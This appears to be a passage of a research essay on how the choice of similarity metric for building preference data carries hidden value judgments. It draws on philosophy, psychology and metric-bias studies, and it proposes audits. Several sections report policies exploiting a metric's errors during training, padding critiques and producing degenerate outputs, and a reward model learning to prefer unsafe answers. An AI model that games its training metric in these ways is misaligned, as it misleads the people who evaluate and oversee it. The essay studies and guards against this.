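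Leaving out "grey or on the water" because it seems contrived means giving it a weight of zero, which already departs from counting all properties equally. Even then, the swan on the bank shares as many properties with the duckling as with the other swan. To make the swans more alike, one has to give colour more weight than location. Someone rescuing birds from an oil spill on the pond would instead give location more weight.

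Whether a property looks contrived can also depend on the vocabulary one starts from. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) groups the ugly duckling theorem with Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a made-up word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. In a language where "grue" is a basic word, "green" would need a date in its definition.

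Philosophers have looked for weights that don't depend on anyone's purposes. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, reviews ways to escape the theorem and argues for weighting properties by how natural or important they are. If some properties mark divisions in nature, as being an electron seems to, then some similarities are matters of fact. Goodman, however, argues that importance varies with context and interests. The dispute matters less for preference data, because a developer could not work out from even a complete list of nature's divisions how much comfort to give up for an extra metre of clearance.

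The theorem shows that similarity judgments need unequal weights on properties, and that these weights must come from some source. An encoder represents only some properties, and its training weights them unequally, often using data from people. The theorem doesn't show whether those weights are sensible, so some metrics can still be better than others.

### Adding up several respects

*It Simply Does Not Add Up* (2010) uses voting theory to argue that there is no good general way to combine different respects of similarity into one verdict, even when people agree on which respects to compare. For example, a developer who ranks three traffic rollouts by how close they come to the recorded drive in each of three respects would still have to combine the three rankings into one.

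| Respect | Closest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | A | B | C |
| Speed | B | C | A |
| Comfort | C | A | B |

If the response that is better in most respects wins each pair, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can match all three labels, because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

The paper then applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections. Under certain conditions, if a rule always combines rankings in several respects into a consistent overall ranking, one respect must be a dictator, which means it overrides the others whenever it ranks one candidate above another.

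Metrics such as the weighted driving distance avoid the circle by using the sizes of the differences and a fixed exchange rate between them. *It Simply Does Not Add Up* denies that this helps in general, because more similarity in one respect need not make up for less in another, even when both are measured numerically. This should worry a philosopher who wants overall similarity to be a fact about the world. A developer can still choose a rate, but then has to defend it as a choice. A developer may sometimes even want a dictator, a single respect that overrides the others, as in the driving score that an at-fault collision can reduce to zero.

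### Human similarity judgments also shift

People compare things all the time without stating respects or weights, and they often agree. Amos Tversky, a psychologist, tried to describe how they do it. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, represents each object by a set of features. If $A$ and $B$ are the feature sets of objects $a$ and $b$, then the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A\cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A).$$

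The three terms stand for the features that both objects have, those that only $a$ has, and those that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights that can change with the task.

A related formula in the same paper divides instead of subtracting:

$$S(a,b) = \frac{f(A\cap B)}{f(A\cap B)+\alpha f(A-B)+\beta f(B-A)}.$$

If $a$ is an output, $b$ is its reference and $f$ counts features, then $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ give recall, and $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$ gives $F_1$. The judges that learned to pad their critiques were trained on a score with $\alpha = 0$, which did not penalize extra points. So choosing between recall and $F_1$ means deciding whether additions or omissions are worse. Most people would say that omissions are worse in a list of a patient's allergies, but would probably say that additions are worse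 in a list of suspects.

Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can differ, similarity need not be the same in both directions. People in Tversky's studies rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Cosine similarity always gives the same value both ways.

Judgments also changed with the alternatives on offer. When one group of 35 people chose which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49% picked Sweden and 36% Hungary. For a second group, Norway replaced Poland, and 14% picked Sweden and 60% Hungary. Tversky's explanation is that people sort the countries into groups, and the options affect how they sort them. With Poland present, people in the 1970s would have grouped the countries by political system, which puts Austria with Sweden, while with Norway present they would have grouped them by region, which puts Austria with Hungary.

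Austria is a striking example, but the average shift over 20 such sets was only 9 percentage points. Norway may also have drawn choices away from Sweden without changing how people saw Austria. But Tversky found the same kind of effect when people ranked all the options, which a loss of first choices would not explain. *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) replicated the effect in two preregistered studies. Preference labels for images had a similar weakness, since a third image could flip the label of the other two.

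The wording of the question matters as well. Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When he asked another group which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanies. People apparently gave shared features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference, and they could think of more similarities and more differences between countries they knew well. Annotators asked to pick the output "closer to the reference" may therefore give different labels from annotators asked to reject the output that "departs more from it".

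Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, found that comparing things can change which features people see in them. They drew ambiguous shapes, such as a comb-like figure that could be seen as having three or four prongs. Twenty-four students listed the similarities and differences between each ambiguous shape and a neighbouring one. They tended to describe the comb-like figure as having three prongs when its neighbour clearly had three, and four when its neighbour had four. Descriptions that fitted the neighbour's reading came up an average of 15.75 times per set of drawings, compared with 4.86 for the other reading.

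Medin and colleagues reply to Goodman's dismissal of similarity that the process of comparing things determines the respects in which they count as similar, in regular ways that psychologists can study. They also object that Goodman ignores how people combine many properties into one judgment, a step that remains even after the respects are listed. *Mainstream and avant-garde similarity*, a review of work from Goldstone's field, adds that people need flexible similarity in some situations and a fairly constant kind in others, particularly when they know little about the things they are comparing.

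This is a fair defence of similarity as a subject for psychology, and it somewhat supports starting with a general-purpose encoder when a developer knows little about the task. It gives less support to treating the encoder as neutral. A typical sentence encoder gives a text the same embedding whatever the comparison, so it can't shift the basis of comparison from political systems to geography as people do. *Similarity in Context* also reports cases of circular human judgments, in which people judged A closer to a target than B, B closer than C, and C closer than A.

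### How serious would a mistake be?

A metric needs weights, but this doesn't show that choosing them is an ethical matter, since a botanist also weights some features of a plant above others. The link to ethics comes from an older debate about scientific evidence.

Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want very high confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

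The principle has a simple form if one picks the option with the lower expected cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the hypothesis is true, $c_a$ the cost of accepting it if it is false, and $c_r$ the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting is better when $(1-p)\,c_a < p\,c_r$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{c_a}{c_a+c_r}.$$

If shipping bad buckles is three times as bad as scrapping good ones, 75% confidence that they are good is enough to ship them. If releasing a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as destroying a safe one, the threshold is 99.9%. The evidence determines $p$, but not how bad a death is compared with a wasted batch.

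In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. He considers a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus, which a doctor may want to give to a child and a vet to a pet monkey. The same probability that the batch is safe could be high enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who declares it safe or unsafe for both uses will serve one of them badly. Jeffrey argues that the scientist should report the probability and let the doctor and the vet weigh the consequences of a mistake.

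Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but admitted that his view faced great, possibly fatal, difficulties. His view requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses. In a footnote, he added that in one leading theory, choosing the function that measures this support is itself a practical decision.

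A preference label resembles an accepted hypothesis in Rudner's argument. The distance is the evidence, and the label is the claim that one output is better. Developers often set a threshold by discarding pairs with nearly equal distances, but they base it on the size of the gap, not on what the policy might learn from a wrong label. A metric that mislabels one pair in ten might be acceptable for choosing between greetings but not between drug doses.

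Following Jeffrey, a developer could pass on the separate distances in collision, clearance and comfort, and leave the weighting to whoever trains the policy. That would serve a taxi company and an ambulance service better than a single set of labels. Somebody would still have to choose which features to measure, much as Jeffrey's footnote concedes for measures of support. DPO also needs a winner and a loser, so the weighting must happen before training. Steele makes a related point in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. She agrees with critics of Rudner's original argument, but maintains that experts who advise governments have to make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

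### Would people who agree on the facts still disagree?

One way to tell errors from value judgments is to ask whether two people who agree on all the facts would still disagree about the metric. These facts include what each output contains, what the metric measures and how the policy will behave after training.

Anyone who wanted the block moved will see a robot that drops it as a failure. Once they see that a metric produces such a robot, they will want to replace the metric. Now suppose two engineers are comparing rollouts in which a car overtakes a cyclist. In rollout A, the car steers about as gently as the recorded driver did but passes 0.8 metres closer to the cyclist. In rollout B, its clearance differs from the recorded driver's by only 0.2 metres, but it brakes harder.

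| Rollout | Error in clearance | Error in control effort |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With squared errors, A is closer to the recording if both features have equal weight, and B is closer if clearance has the traffic study's weight of 2. The engineers can check every measurement and still disagree, because one cares more about the passenger and the other about the cyclist.

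Most of the cases contain choices of both sorts.

| Case | Both people would call it an error | They could still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Copying a collision that exists only because of a faulty map | Comfort against clearance |
| Robots | Labels that make the arm worse at lifting a cube | Speed against gentle handling |
| Images | A loop of bowel that the patient doesn't have | Invented leaves against an honest blur |
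| Translation | The same hotel review for hundreds of different sentences | Natural phrasing against literal wording |
| Chat | Credit for repeating one point six times | Headings and lists against plain prose |
| Code | Wiping out all positive stock counts | Readable code against faster code |
| Opinions | Predicting that someone will endorse the opposite view | Whose votes define closeness |

When a choice of metric mixes technical error with value judgment, it helps to ask how unusual a person's values would have to be to justify it. A reader of the Chinese user reviews would have to give fluency points nearly four times as much weight as accuracy points to prefer the translations that MetricX selected. Some readers may do so, but a shop that needs to give customers correct stock information probably wouldn't, so this choice looks mostly like an error. Using position error for traffic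 is a more even mix. It can't distinguish a harmless late start from a dangerous one, which is a technical defect, but people may also disagree about how much punctuality should count.

The test has to cover people outside the team whom the system will affect. Two engineers may agree about comfort and clearance because they share a taste, or because neither of them cycles, and their agreement doesn't make the choice of weight a matter of fact. The purpose must also be clear. Someone restoring holiday photographs and someone reading number plates want different metrics, but much of their disagreement may disappear once they say which job they mean. Some choices involve neither an error nor a value, because the options give nearly the same result. Replacing the encoder in the study of realistic bugs, for example, barely changed the repair rate.

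### Can validation settle it?

A developer might accept these points about similarity and still deny that choosing a metric is a value judgment. To this developer, the metric is a noisy proxy for human judgment, not a definition of quality. The developer can collect human judgments, test several metrics against them and keep the one that agrees best. The choice would then be empirical, and philosophical worries about which respects to compare and how to weight them would be irrelevant.

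This objection is right about errors. Human checks showed that COMET handles numbers poorly, votes showed that cosine similarity gives stance too little weight, and user rankings produced a much better robot encoder. None of this required a theory of value. Validation also lets a developer use a metric without knowing its weights, which matters for encoders whose weights nobody can interpret.

A validation study has to choose which pairs to test. BGE-large did better than chance on real votes but failed on nearly all the triplets where wording and stance conflicted, so a developer who cares about typical debates would judge it differently from one who fears rare reversals. The study also has to choose what its raters see and what question they answer. For example, people who judge restored photographs without seeing the originals can reward sharpness but can't penalise a wrong face. Tversky's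 results on Austria and the two Germanies suggest that the other options offered and the wording of the question can also change the answer.

Researchers must also choose the raters. Suppose that 100 people compare pairs of drives, and in every pair 70 prefer the smoother drive while the same 30, who cycle to work, prefer the one with more clearance. A metric that always ranks the smoother drive higher agrees with 70% of the judgments, and no other metric can do better. If all 100 people instead agreed on every pair, a metric that got 30% of the pairs wrong would also score 70%. More accurate measurement would improve the second metric, but the first already has the highest possible score, even though it goes against the cyclists' preference in every pair. Only a different rule for combining people's judgments could give the cyclists' preference more weight.

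Goodman makes a more radical version of this reply. Psychologists can map colours or tones by asking people to compare them under controlled conditions. Goodman doubts that anyone can check such a map against ordinary judgments, because people make those under poorly defined conditions. He thinks the laboratory results create a measure of similarity more than they reflect one, and that the measure then influences how people judge. His view goes too far for cases like the reversed opinions, where participants' votes came from outside the experiment. It fits better with annotation projects in which raters learn a scoring scheme, because whoever wrote the scheme has already decided how many points to deduct for a mistranslated price.

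The developer can correctly answer that choosing raters and pairs is a value judgment about the validation and not about the metric, but the metric still depends on that judgment. Making the judgment during validation is progress, because people can discuss a list of raters more easily than the coordinates of an embedding.

### What "hidden" means

Rudner thought value judgments were unavoidable in science. He worried about scientists who made them without noticing, which left part of their method "scientifically out of control". He wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before they ruled out an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously faced the question in that form.

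A value judgment in preference data can likewise be hidden without anyone having concealed it. It may be undocumented, so a later user can't find out what was chosen. The traffic study, for example, publishes its five weights but not the units of the features. A judgment may also be unexamined, even when it is fully documented. Luu and colleagues documented their choice of the shortest demonstrations but did not test what the robot learns about care from them.

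Finally, a judgment may be unintended. BERTScore was designed to recognise paraphrases, and as a side effect it gives little weight to one wrong month in a six-word sentence. Calling this a judgment stretches the word, since nobody chose that weight. But a policy trained on the resulting labels learns from it just as it would from a deliberate choice, and people who depend on the date have the same reason to object.

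## Tests that show what a metric rewards

Even a judgment that nobody intended or wrote down affects the labels, so an auditor, whether the developer or somebody outside the team, can look for it there. The tests below run roughly from the least to the most effort, and each can miss faults that another would catch.

### Relabelling the same pairs

The auditor keeps the outputs and references, labels the pairs again with other metrics, and counts the label flips. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs and a second metric flips 1,800 of them. The two metrics agree on 82% of pairs, but two unrelated metrics would already agree on about half. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit for comparing sets of labels, correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

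$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.82 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.64.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

The next step is to find where the flips occur. If most involve two outputs at nearly the same distance from the reference, discarding close pairs will remove them. If they cluster in one kind of pair, the metrics score some specific feature differently. Suppose the two outputs contain different numbers in 500 of the 10,000 pairs, and 300 of those 500 pairs flip. The flip rate is then 60% among these pairs and 16% elsewhere, so the auditor should read these pairs first.

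A random sample of the flips also shows which metric is closer to human judgment. On the other 8,200 pairs, the metrics are right or wrong together, so only the flips can separate them. Suppose people read 200 flips and side with the original metric in 130, or 65%. Over the whole dataset, the original metric then agrees with people more often by

$$0.18 \times (0.65 - 0.35) = 0.054,$$

or 5.4 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between 3.0 and 7.8. A sample of 200 from the whole dataset would have contained only about 36 flips and told the auditor much less.

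Amrhein and Sennrich discovered COMET's trouble with numbers and names by comparing the translations that different metrics selected. From English into German, the translations selected by a character-overlap metric scored 62.4 out of 100 for matching the people's names in the human reference, while those selected by the 2020 version of COMET scored 54.2. A second human translation scored only 77.7, partly because the program that recognises names makes mistakes. They also found reversed meanings and nonsensical German compound words, but did not count them.

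Relabelling can't reveal an error that all the metrics share, because such an error causes no flips. Including a different kind of metric therefore helps, even a crude one such as word overlap.

### One controlled change at a time

An auditor can estimate a metric's hidden weights by changing one thing in a good output and recording how far the score falls. A harmless change, such as a paraphrase, provides a comparison. The figures in this table are made up.

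| Change to a correct answer | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 0.08 |
| One wrong number | 0.02 |
| Opposite recommendation | 0.04 |
| Friendly tone made curt | 0.12 |

This metric penalizes a curt tone as much as six wrong numbers. Some developers might defend a large penalty for rudeness, but the metric also penalizes a paraphrase four times as much as a wrong number, which hardly anyone would want. If one output paraphrases the reference correctly and the other copies it with a wrong number, the metric will label the copy as better.

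When Amrhein and Sennrich ran this test on COMET, changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average. The scores of two good human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, so a wrong number moved the score about a third as much as an ordinary difference in wording. Replacing the translation with an unrelated sentence lowered the score by 1.28 to 1.56, so COMET did detect gross errors.

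The size of the drop in score matters as well as its direction, because real candidates differ in several ways at once and other differences easily outweigh a small penalty for a wrong number. COMET looked reliable in an earlier test at a translation contest because it mostly ranked a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers, but that ranking doesn't show how large the penalty was.

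The constructed triplets that Blair and colleagues used for political opinions are a variant of this test. Each triplet contains a text, a candidate that reverses its stance, and a candidate that changes its wording. Comparing the candidates shows which change lowers the similarity score more, but not how much each change lowers it. To measure that, an auditor should score each candidate separately against the unchanged text.

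This test covers only the errors that somebody thought to insert. Those errors may also be unlike the ones a model makes, since a single wrong digit in an otherwise perfect translation is rare.

### Groups of speakers

Some changes to a text should not lower its score because they reflect only who is writing or whom the text describes. In *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text*, Sun, Sellam and colleagues (2023) proposed a test for dialect that compares how much a metric's score drops when a sentence is rewritten in another dialect with how much it drops when the sentence's meaning is changed. A metric fails if the change of meaning lowers the score no more than the change of dialect does. They found that the leading metrics of the time often failed. As a first attempt at a remedy, they trained a metric on information about regions and languages.

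In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography*, Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues (2023) adapted the test to Swiss German, which has no standard spelling. They collected machine translations that native speakers had rated perfect, paired those that differed in spelling, and changed the meaning of one translation in each pair by hand. The last column below counts the words each sentence shares with the first, which serves as the reference.

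| Swiss German sentence | Meaning | Shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige behandlet worde | Six staff were treated for injuries | 7 of 7 |
| Sächs Mitarbeiter sy wäg Verletzige behandlet worde | The same | 4 of 7 |
| Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige beschtraft worde | Six staff were punished because of injuries | 6 of 7 |

Labeling by shared words would mark the sentence in which the injured staff were punished as the preferred one. Aepli and colleagues found that neither the overlap metrics nor the versions of COMET they tested were reliable for Swiss German, although learned metrics could in principle do better than overlap metrics. The problem was worst for single sentences, and preference pairs often compare texts of about that length. Aepli and colleagues tried to make COMET more robust by training it further on 500,000 Swiss German sentences, or on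 ratings data with typing errors added to 15% of the words, but much room for improvement remained.

*BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) uses a similar design to test for social bias. Its references repeat a noun where a pronoun would be natural, as in "The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help". One candidate replaces the repeated noun with "she" and the other with "he". Nothing in the reference indicates the person's gender, so a fair metric should score both candidates the same. The table gives BERTScore's results, rescaled so that the lowest score in the test set is 0 and the highest is 100.

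| Person the pronoun refers to | Score with "she" | Score with "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 70.1 | 38.9 |
| Nurse | 72.5 | 53.4 |
| Chief | 43.0 | 63.4 |
| Manager | 44.4 | 71.0 |

Over 396 such pairs, the average gap was between 7 and 21 points for five metrics built on language models, including BERTScore and BLEURT. It was below 1.3 for five overlap metrics, probably because neither pronoun occurs in the reference. In one example from the paper, MoverScore, a relative of BERTScore, matched "she" with "nurse" but "he" only with "the". The language-model metrics also generally had larger gaps than the overlap metrics on smaller sets of pairs covering race, religion, age, appearance and social class. On age and class, however, the overlap metrics also had fairly large gaps, because the substituted words changed more of the text.

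The paper averages the size of the gaps and ignores their direction, so a metric that is merely erratic would also count as biased. For preference data, counting how often the stereotyped version scores higher is more useful, since labels don't record the size of a gap. A policy trained on labels like those in the table would learn to write "she" for nurses and "he" for managers.

These studies tested metrics from 2023 or earlier, and newer encoders may do better, as the result from *The Dialect Tax* suggests. But language models still have trouble with dialect. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reports that email agents did worse on all three of its benchmarks when the requests were in dialect. The study deliberately tested a worst case, with dialect features as dense as any real speaker would use, and it measured the agents' behavior rather than metric scores. Its findings are a reason to repeat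 the older tests on current metrics, but they don't show how those tests would turn out.

For English, an auditor can generate test sentences with *Multi-VALUE* (2022), a set of rules that change a sentence's grammar to that of a dialect while preserving its meaning. The rules always apply the dialect's obligatory features but apply some others only part of the time, so the test sentences need not contain every possible dialect feature. Such tests can still miss groups for whom nobody has written rules or sentence pairs.

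### Describing the dataset in words

The tests so far examine the metric. An auditor can also examine the finished dataset and ask what separates the winning outputs from the losing ones. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, have a language model answer this question in plain sentences. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write principles and a model labels outputs by them. The inverse method starts with the labels and looks for principles that would reproduce them:

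1. A language model reads single pairs with their labels and proposes rules, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar rules by their embeddings and keeps one from each group.
3. The language model applies each remaining rule to the pairs, and a program counts how often the rule gives the recorded label.
4. The rules that help most form the "constitution".

On small datasets labelled by known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, the method often recovered rules close to the real ones. When the researchers flipped every human label in the AlpacaEval dataset, an ordinary language-model judge agreed with only 34% of the flipped labels. A judge that followed a constitution the method had learned from half of the flipped data agreed with 61% of the labels in the other half.

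The method also found preferences that the datasets' makers may not have wanted. In AlpacaEval, choosing the answer with a numbered list matched 73% of the human labels where the rule applied. Choosing the neutral answer over the informative one matched 58% in PRISM, a set of conversations on contested topics, but only 41% in Chatbot Arena.

A list of rules doesn't specify which rule wins when two conflict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) kept the rules fixed and compared a language model that weighed them freely with a majority vote among them. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs, and the language model reproduced about 65% of the original labels, compared with 50% for guessing. *Democratic ICAI* tries to capture more of the reasoning by having several personas debate each comparison.

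Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from embeddings instead of proposed rules. They subtract one response's embedding from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each difference from a few active features. Theirs has 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model names each feature after reading five pairs where that feature is strong, and the researchers keep the name only if it predicts the feature on other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

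| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

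The sustainability result shows why such descriptions need checking. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found answers that brought up sustainability when the user had asked about outfits for a formal event or how to build a website. The annotators probably disliked the irrelevance. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A model trained on these labels might still learn to avoid sustainability when it is relevant.

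Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking ten features from each method per dataset. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed the Arena users' preference for unsafe answers, but the rules it found were broader, and some added information that the other method lacked.

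Neither paper applied its method to distance-built preferences. Both methods could be applied to such preferences for text, since the cats-and-dogs test already used labels that followed a fixed rule. An auditor of distance-built data knows the rule, but not which traits it favours among these particular outputs. *Feedback Forensics* is convenient for finding out, because it compares several sets of labels for the same pairs, one trait at a time. It scores a trait by multiplying the kappa between the trait and the labels by the share of pairs in which the trait differs. For the trait of being longer, the score was 0.30 and 0.32 with two expert annotators' labels, 0.37 with those of two non-experts, and 0.38 with those of GPT-4-Turbo. A metric's labels could replace GPT-4-Turbo's in this comparison.

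The embedding-based method can also show how paired outputs differ before anyone labels them. Responses in PRISM, which came from 21 models, differed in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Those in Community Alignment came from one model asked for diverse values, and differed more in content. These differences matter because a metric can only rank outputs by the ways they differ. If a robot's sampled rollouts are all equally hasty, ranking them can't train it to be cautious, whichever metric is used.

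Both methods could miss the faults an auditor most wants to find. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. If an embedding-based metric doesn't detect wrong numbers, a description built on embeddings probably won't mention numbers either.

### Comparing the labels with a human sample

To measure how often a metric's labels match human judgment, the auditor draws pairs at random and has people label them without seeing the metric's choice. The number of pairs needed is

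$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{e^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 384.2,$$

so 385 pairs are enough. Here $e$ is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. The formula uses an agreement rate $p$ of 0.5, which requires the largest sample. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many pairs, but the size of the dataset hardly matters, so 385 pairs serve for ten thousand or ten million.

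One person would need only about four and a half hours for 385 pairs, even at the pace at which people ranked the traffic study's scenes with 80 road users.

Raters who see the reference may choose the output that looks more like it, so their judgments would again measure similarity to the reference. For this reason, Aepli and colleagues gave their raters the English source text but not the reference translation. Raters still need some other way to check facts.

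Average agreement can hide errors that all go the same way. Suppose people judge 400 pairs, each with a long and a short answer, and prefer the long one in half of them. Two metrics each differ from the human judgments on 60 pairs.

| | Wrong where people prefer the long answer | Wrong where people prefer the short answer | Agreement | Long answer labelled better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 30 | 30 | 85% | 200 of 400 |
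| Metric B | 0 | 60 | 85% | 260 of 400 |

Metric A's errors weaken the training signal without favouring longer or shorter outputs, whereas Metric B's errors train the policy to produce longer ones. For each property that might matter, such as length, tone or speed, the auditor should therefore count how many disagreements go in each direction.

An average can also hide the results for small groups. If 5% of the pairs concern dialect speakers, a sample of 385 contains about 19 of them, and the group's margin of error is 22 points. Estimating the group's agreement to within 5 points takes 385 pairs from that group.

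Amrhein and Sennrich tried to repair COMET by retraining it with three different penalties for wrong numbers and names. The three versions differed clearly in how much they lowered a translation's score for such errors. But on average, each version's correlation with human ratings of translation systems stayed within 0.006 of the original's. An auditor who looked only at that correlation could not have told which versions penalized these errors more heavily.

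### Training small models on rival labels

Labels that differ on a few hundred pairs may lead to the same or very different behaviour. An auditor can test this by training small copies of the model on the same pairs, changing only the labels, and comparing how the copies behave. The comparison should include traits that the success rate doesn't measure, such as how often a chat model refuses or how hard a robot grips.

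Movva and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on votes from Chatbot Arena and tested whether it could pick the safe answer. It did so 8.9% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned from the votes to prefer unsafe answers. They then flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which a refusal lost most clearly to an answer that complied. A model trained on the corrected labels picked the safe answer 46.2% of the time, and its accuracy on mathematics and other subjects did not change significantly.

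This is strong evidence that a limited set of labels can determine how a trained model handles one kind of request. But the evidence comes from a reward model, and a policy trained on the same pairs might change by a different amount. The auditor also needs several runs for each set of labels. In the code-repair study, the results for ordinary self-play differed by about eight percentage points between two comparisons, which an auditor could easily mistake for an effect of the metric.

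A test on a small model may also miss a fault that a larger model would learn. The small model may never produce outputs that exploit the metric, and a short run may end before such outputs become common.

### Keeping the final evaluation independent

The model trained on the chosen labels needs an evaluation that shares neither features nor training data with the metric being tested. Suppose training raises the metric's score by 3 points, 1 from better quality and 2 from exploiting the metric's errors. An evaluation with none of those errors shows a gain of 1 point, but one that shares half of them shows a gain of 2, so the developer concludes that the model improved twice as much as it did.

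Shared errors can come from common features, as with the realism score in the traffic study, or from common training data, as with translation metrics that learned from the same human ratings. They can also come from the source of the labels. After flipping the 1,000 Arena labels, Movva and colleagues recalculated the site's ranking of chat models. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. A developer who trained on the original votes and tested against the original ranking would have seen the preference for unsafe answers as an improvement.

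*DiaLLM* (2026), a study of models that write in English dialects, sensibly had two native or near-native speakers per dialect compare outputs without knowing which system wrote them, and used an automatic judge from outside the model families under test. A judge from another company may still have learned from similar text, so changing the judge reduces the overlap but may not remove it. Where they exist, outcomes such as a lifted cube, a passed test or a participant's own vote are safer tests, provided the metric was not fitted to them.

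### Faults that appear only under optimisation

Relabelling, controlled changes and the tests for groups of speakers mostly require computing scores, so a developer can run them before any training. Describing the dataset also requires many calls to a language model, and the human sample takes a few hours or days of people's time. All of these take little time and compute compared with training a large model on the wrong labels.

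But they examine outputs that already exist. The hotel review and the critiques that repeated one point became common only during training, so no sample of ordinary outputs would have contained enough of them for anyone to notice.

A useful intermediate test is to sample 100 outputs per input and read the one that the metric scores highest. This optimizes against the metric without training a model, and it exposed COMET's weakness with numbers after the simpler contest test had mostly missed it. Amrhein and Sennrich suggest making such searches a regular part of developing a metric. Selection can find a fault that occurs in one output out of 100, but it would almost never find the hotel review.

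To catch faults of that kind, the developer has to repeat the tests during training, on fresh outputs from the current policy. Plotting the metric's score next to an independent evaluation also helps. If the metric's score keeps rising while the independent one levels off or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the metric's errors, and the developer should read the newest outputs.

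## Who should set the metric and what should be recorded

These tests show a developer roughly what a metric rewards. Someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable, and the tests can't determine who should. Computer scientists and philosophers have debated a closely related question for 15 years in research on whether algorithms treat people fairly.

### Treating similar people similarly

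Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. Researchers call this individual fairness. For any two people $x$ and $y$, it requires

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the probabilities that the system gives person $x$ for each outcome, such as admission or rejection, and $D$ measures how far two people's probabilities differ. The similarity metric $d$ measures how different the two people are for the task. Mathematicians call the limit that $d$ places on $D$ a Lipschitz condition.

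Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the example of two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores. One comes from a less wealthy family, but the metric ignores wealth, so the distance between them is only 0.01. Their admission scores may differ by no more than that distance. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 differ by 0.2, which is twenty times the limit, while scores of 0.90 and 0.89 would comply.

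Dwork and colleagues don't trust a company to choose $d$ for a system it uses. They expect that a regulator would typically impose the metric or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and they want it to be public and open to continual refinement. The company can then pursue its own aims within the limits set by the metric. For example, one advertiser may target people with good credit and another may target people with poor credit, both using the same metric of creditworthiness.

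When preferences are built from distances, whoever chooses the metric also chooses much of what the policy learns to pursue. Dwork and colleagues' argument for making the metric public therefore applies at least as strongly here. They also suggest that users of an online service might choose from a menu of metrics. That would suit photo restoration, where the choice mostly affects the person who makes it, but not traffic, where a passenger's choice also affects cyclists.

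Fleisher objects that the condition doesn't guarantee fairness. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, but applicants who could have succeeded there can still complain. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) shows how easily a system can meet the condition in this empty way. Its system predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and often gave similar defendants scores that differed too much. Shrinking every score towards 0.5 removed all the observed violations and left accuracy at 68.1%. But the average squared error of the predicted probabilities rose from 0.211 to 0.244, close to the 0.25 that results from giving everyone a score of 0.5.

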